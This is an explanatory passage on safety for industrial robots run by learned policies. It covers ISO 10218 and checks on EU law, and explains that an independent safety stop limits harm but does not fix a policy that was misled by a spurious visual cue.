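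ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, with one part for the robot and one for its application and cell. Kim, who cites the 2011 edition, considers its guidance on validating learned policies limited. The 2025 edition describes safety functions in more detail and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people. It still relies on assessing and reducing hazards, so a risk assessment and a crossed test cannot replace each other. After a policy update, the plant should review every part of the cell's risk assessment that depends on how the robot moves.

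Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and legislators can amend a regulation or postpone its application. Before relying on a date or duty, plant operators should check the current text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the edition of the standard named in their contract.

### Why a safety stop doesn't correct the cue

An *independent safety stop* halts the robot without relying on the policy. When a light curtain or floor scanner detects a person, a separate safety controller stops the motors regardless of the policy's commands. Other safety functions can stop the arm if it goes too fast, pushes too hard or leaves its permitted area. Independence matters because a dirty lens or a misleading cue could affect both the policy and a camera-based monitor. Sentinel and Foresight can help reduce scrap and damage, but they aren't safety stops.

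A safety stop of this kind limits the harm from a wrong cue even if nobody has found the cue, but it doesn't make the robot do the job correctly. In Kim's simulations, SmolVLA hit something in 66 of 68 trials, and stopping it sooner would not have made any of those trials succeed. A robot that gently places a part in the wrong fixture stays within its limits on speed, force and position, so the stop never triggers.

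The stop doesn't change the policy's parameters, so after a restart the robot will repeat the mistake as soon as the same cue appears. The plant should therefore record the job, the tray and the camera images at every stop. If the stops occur mostly with one combination, the engineer has another possible cue to check in the next crossed test.
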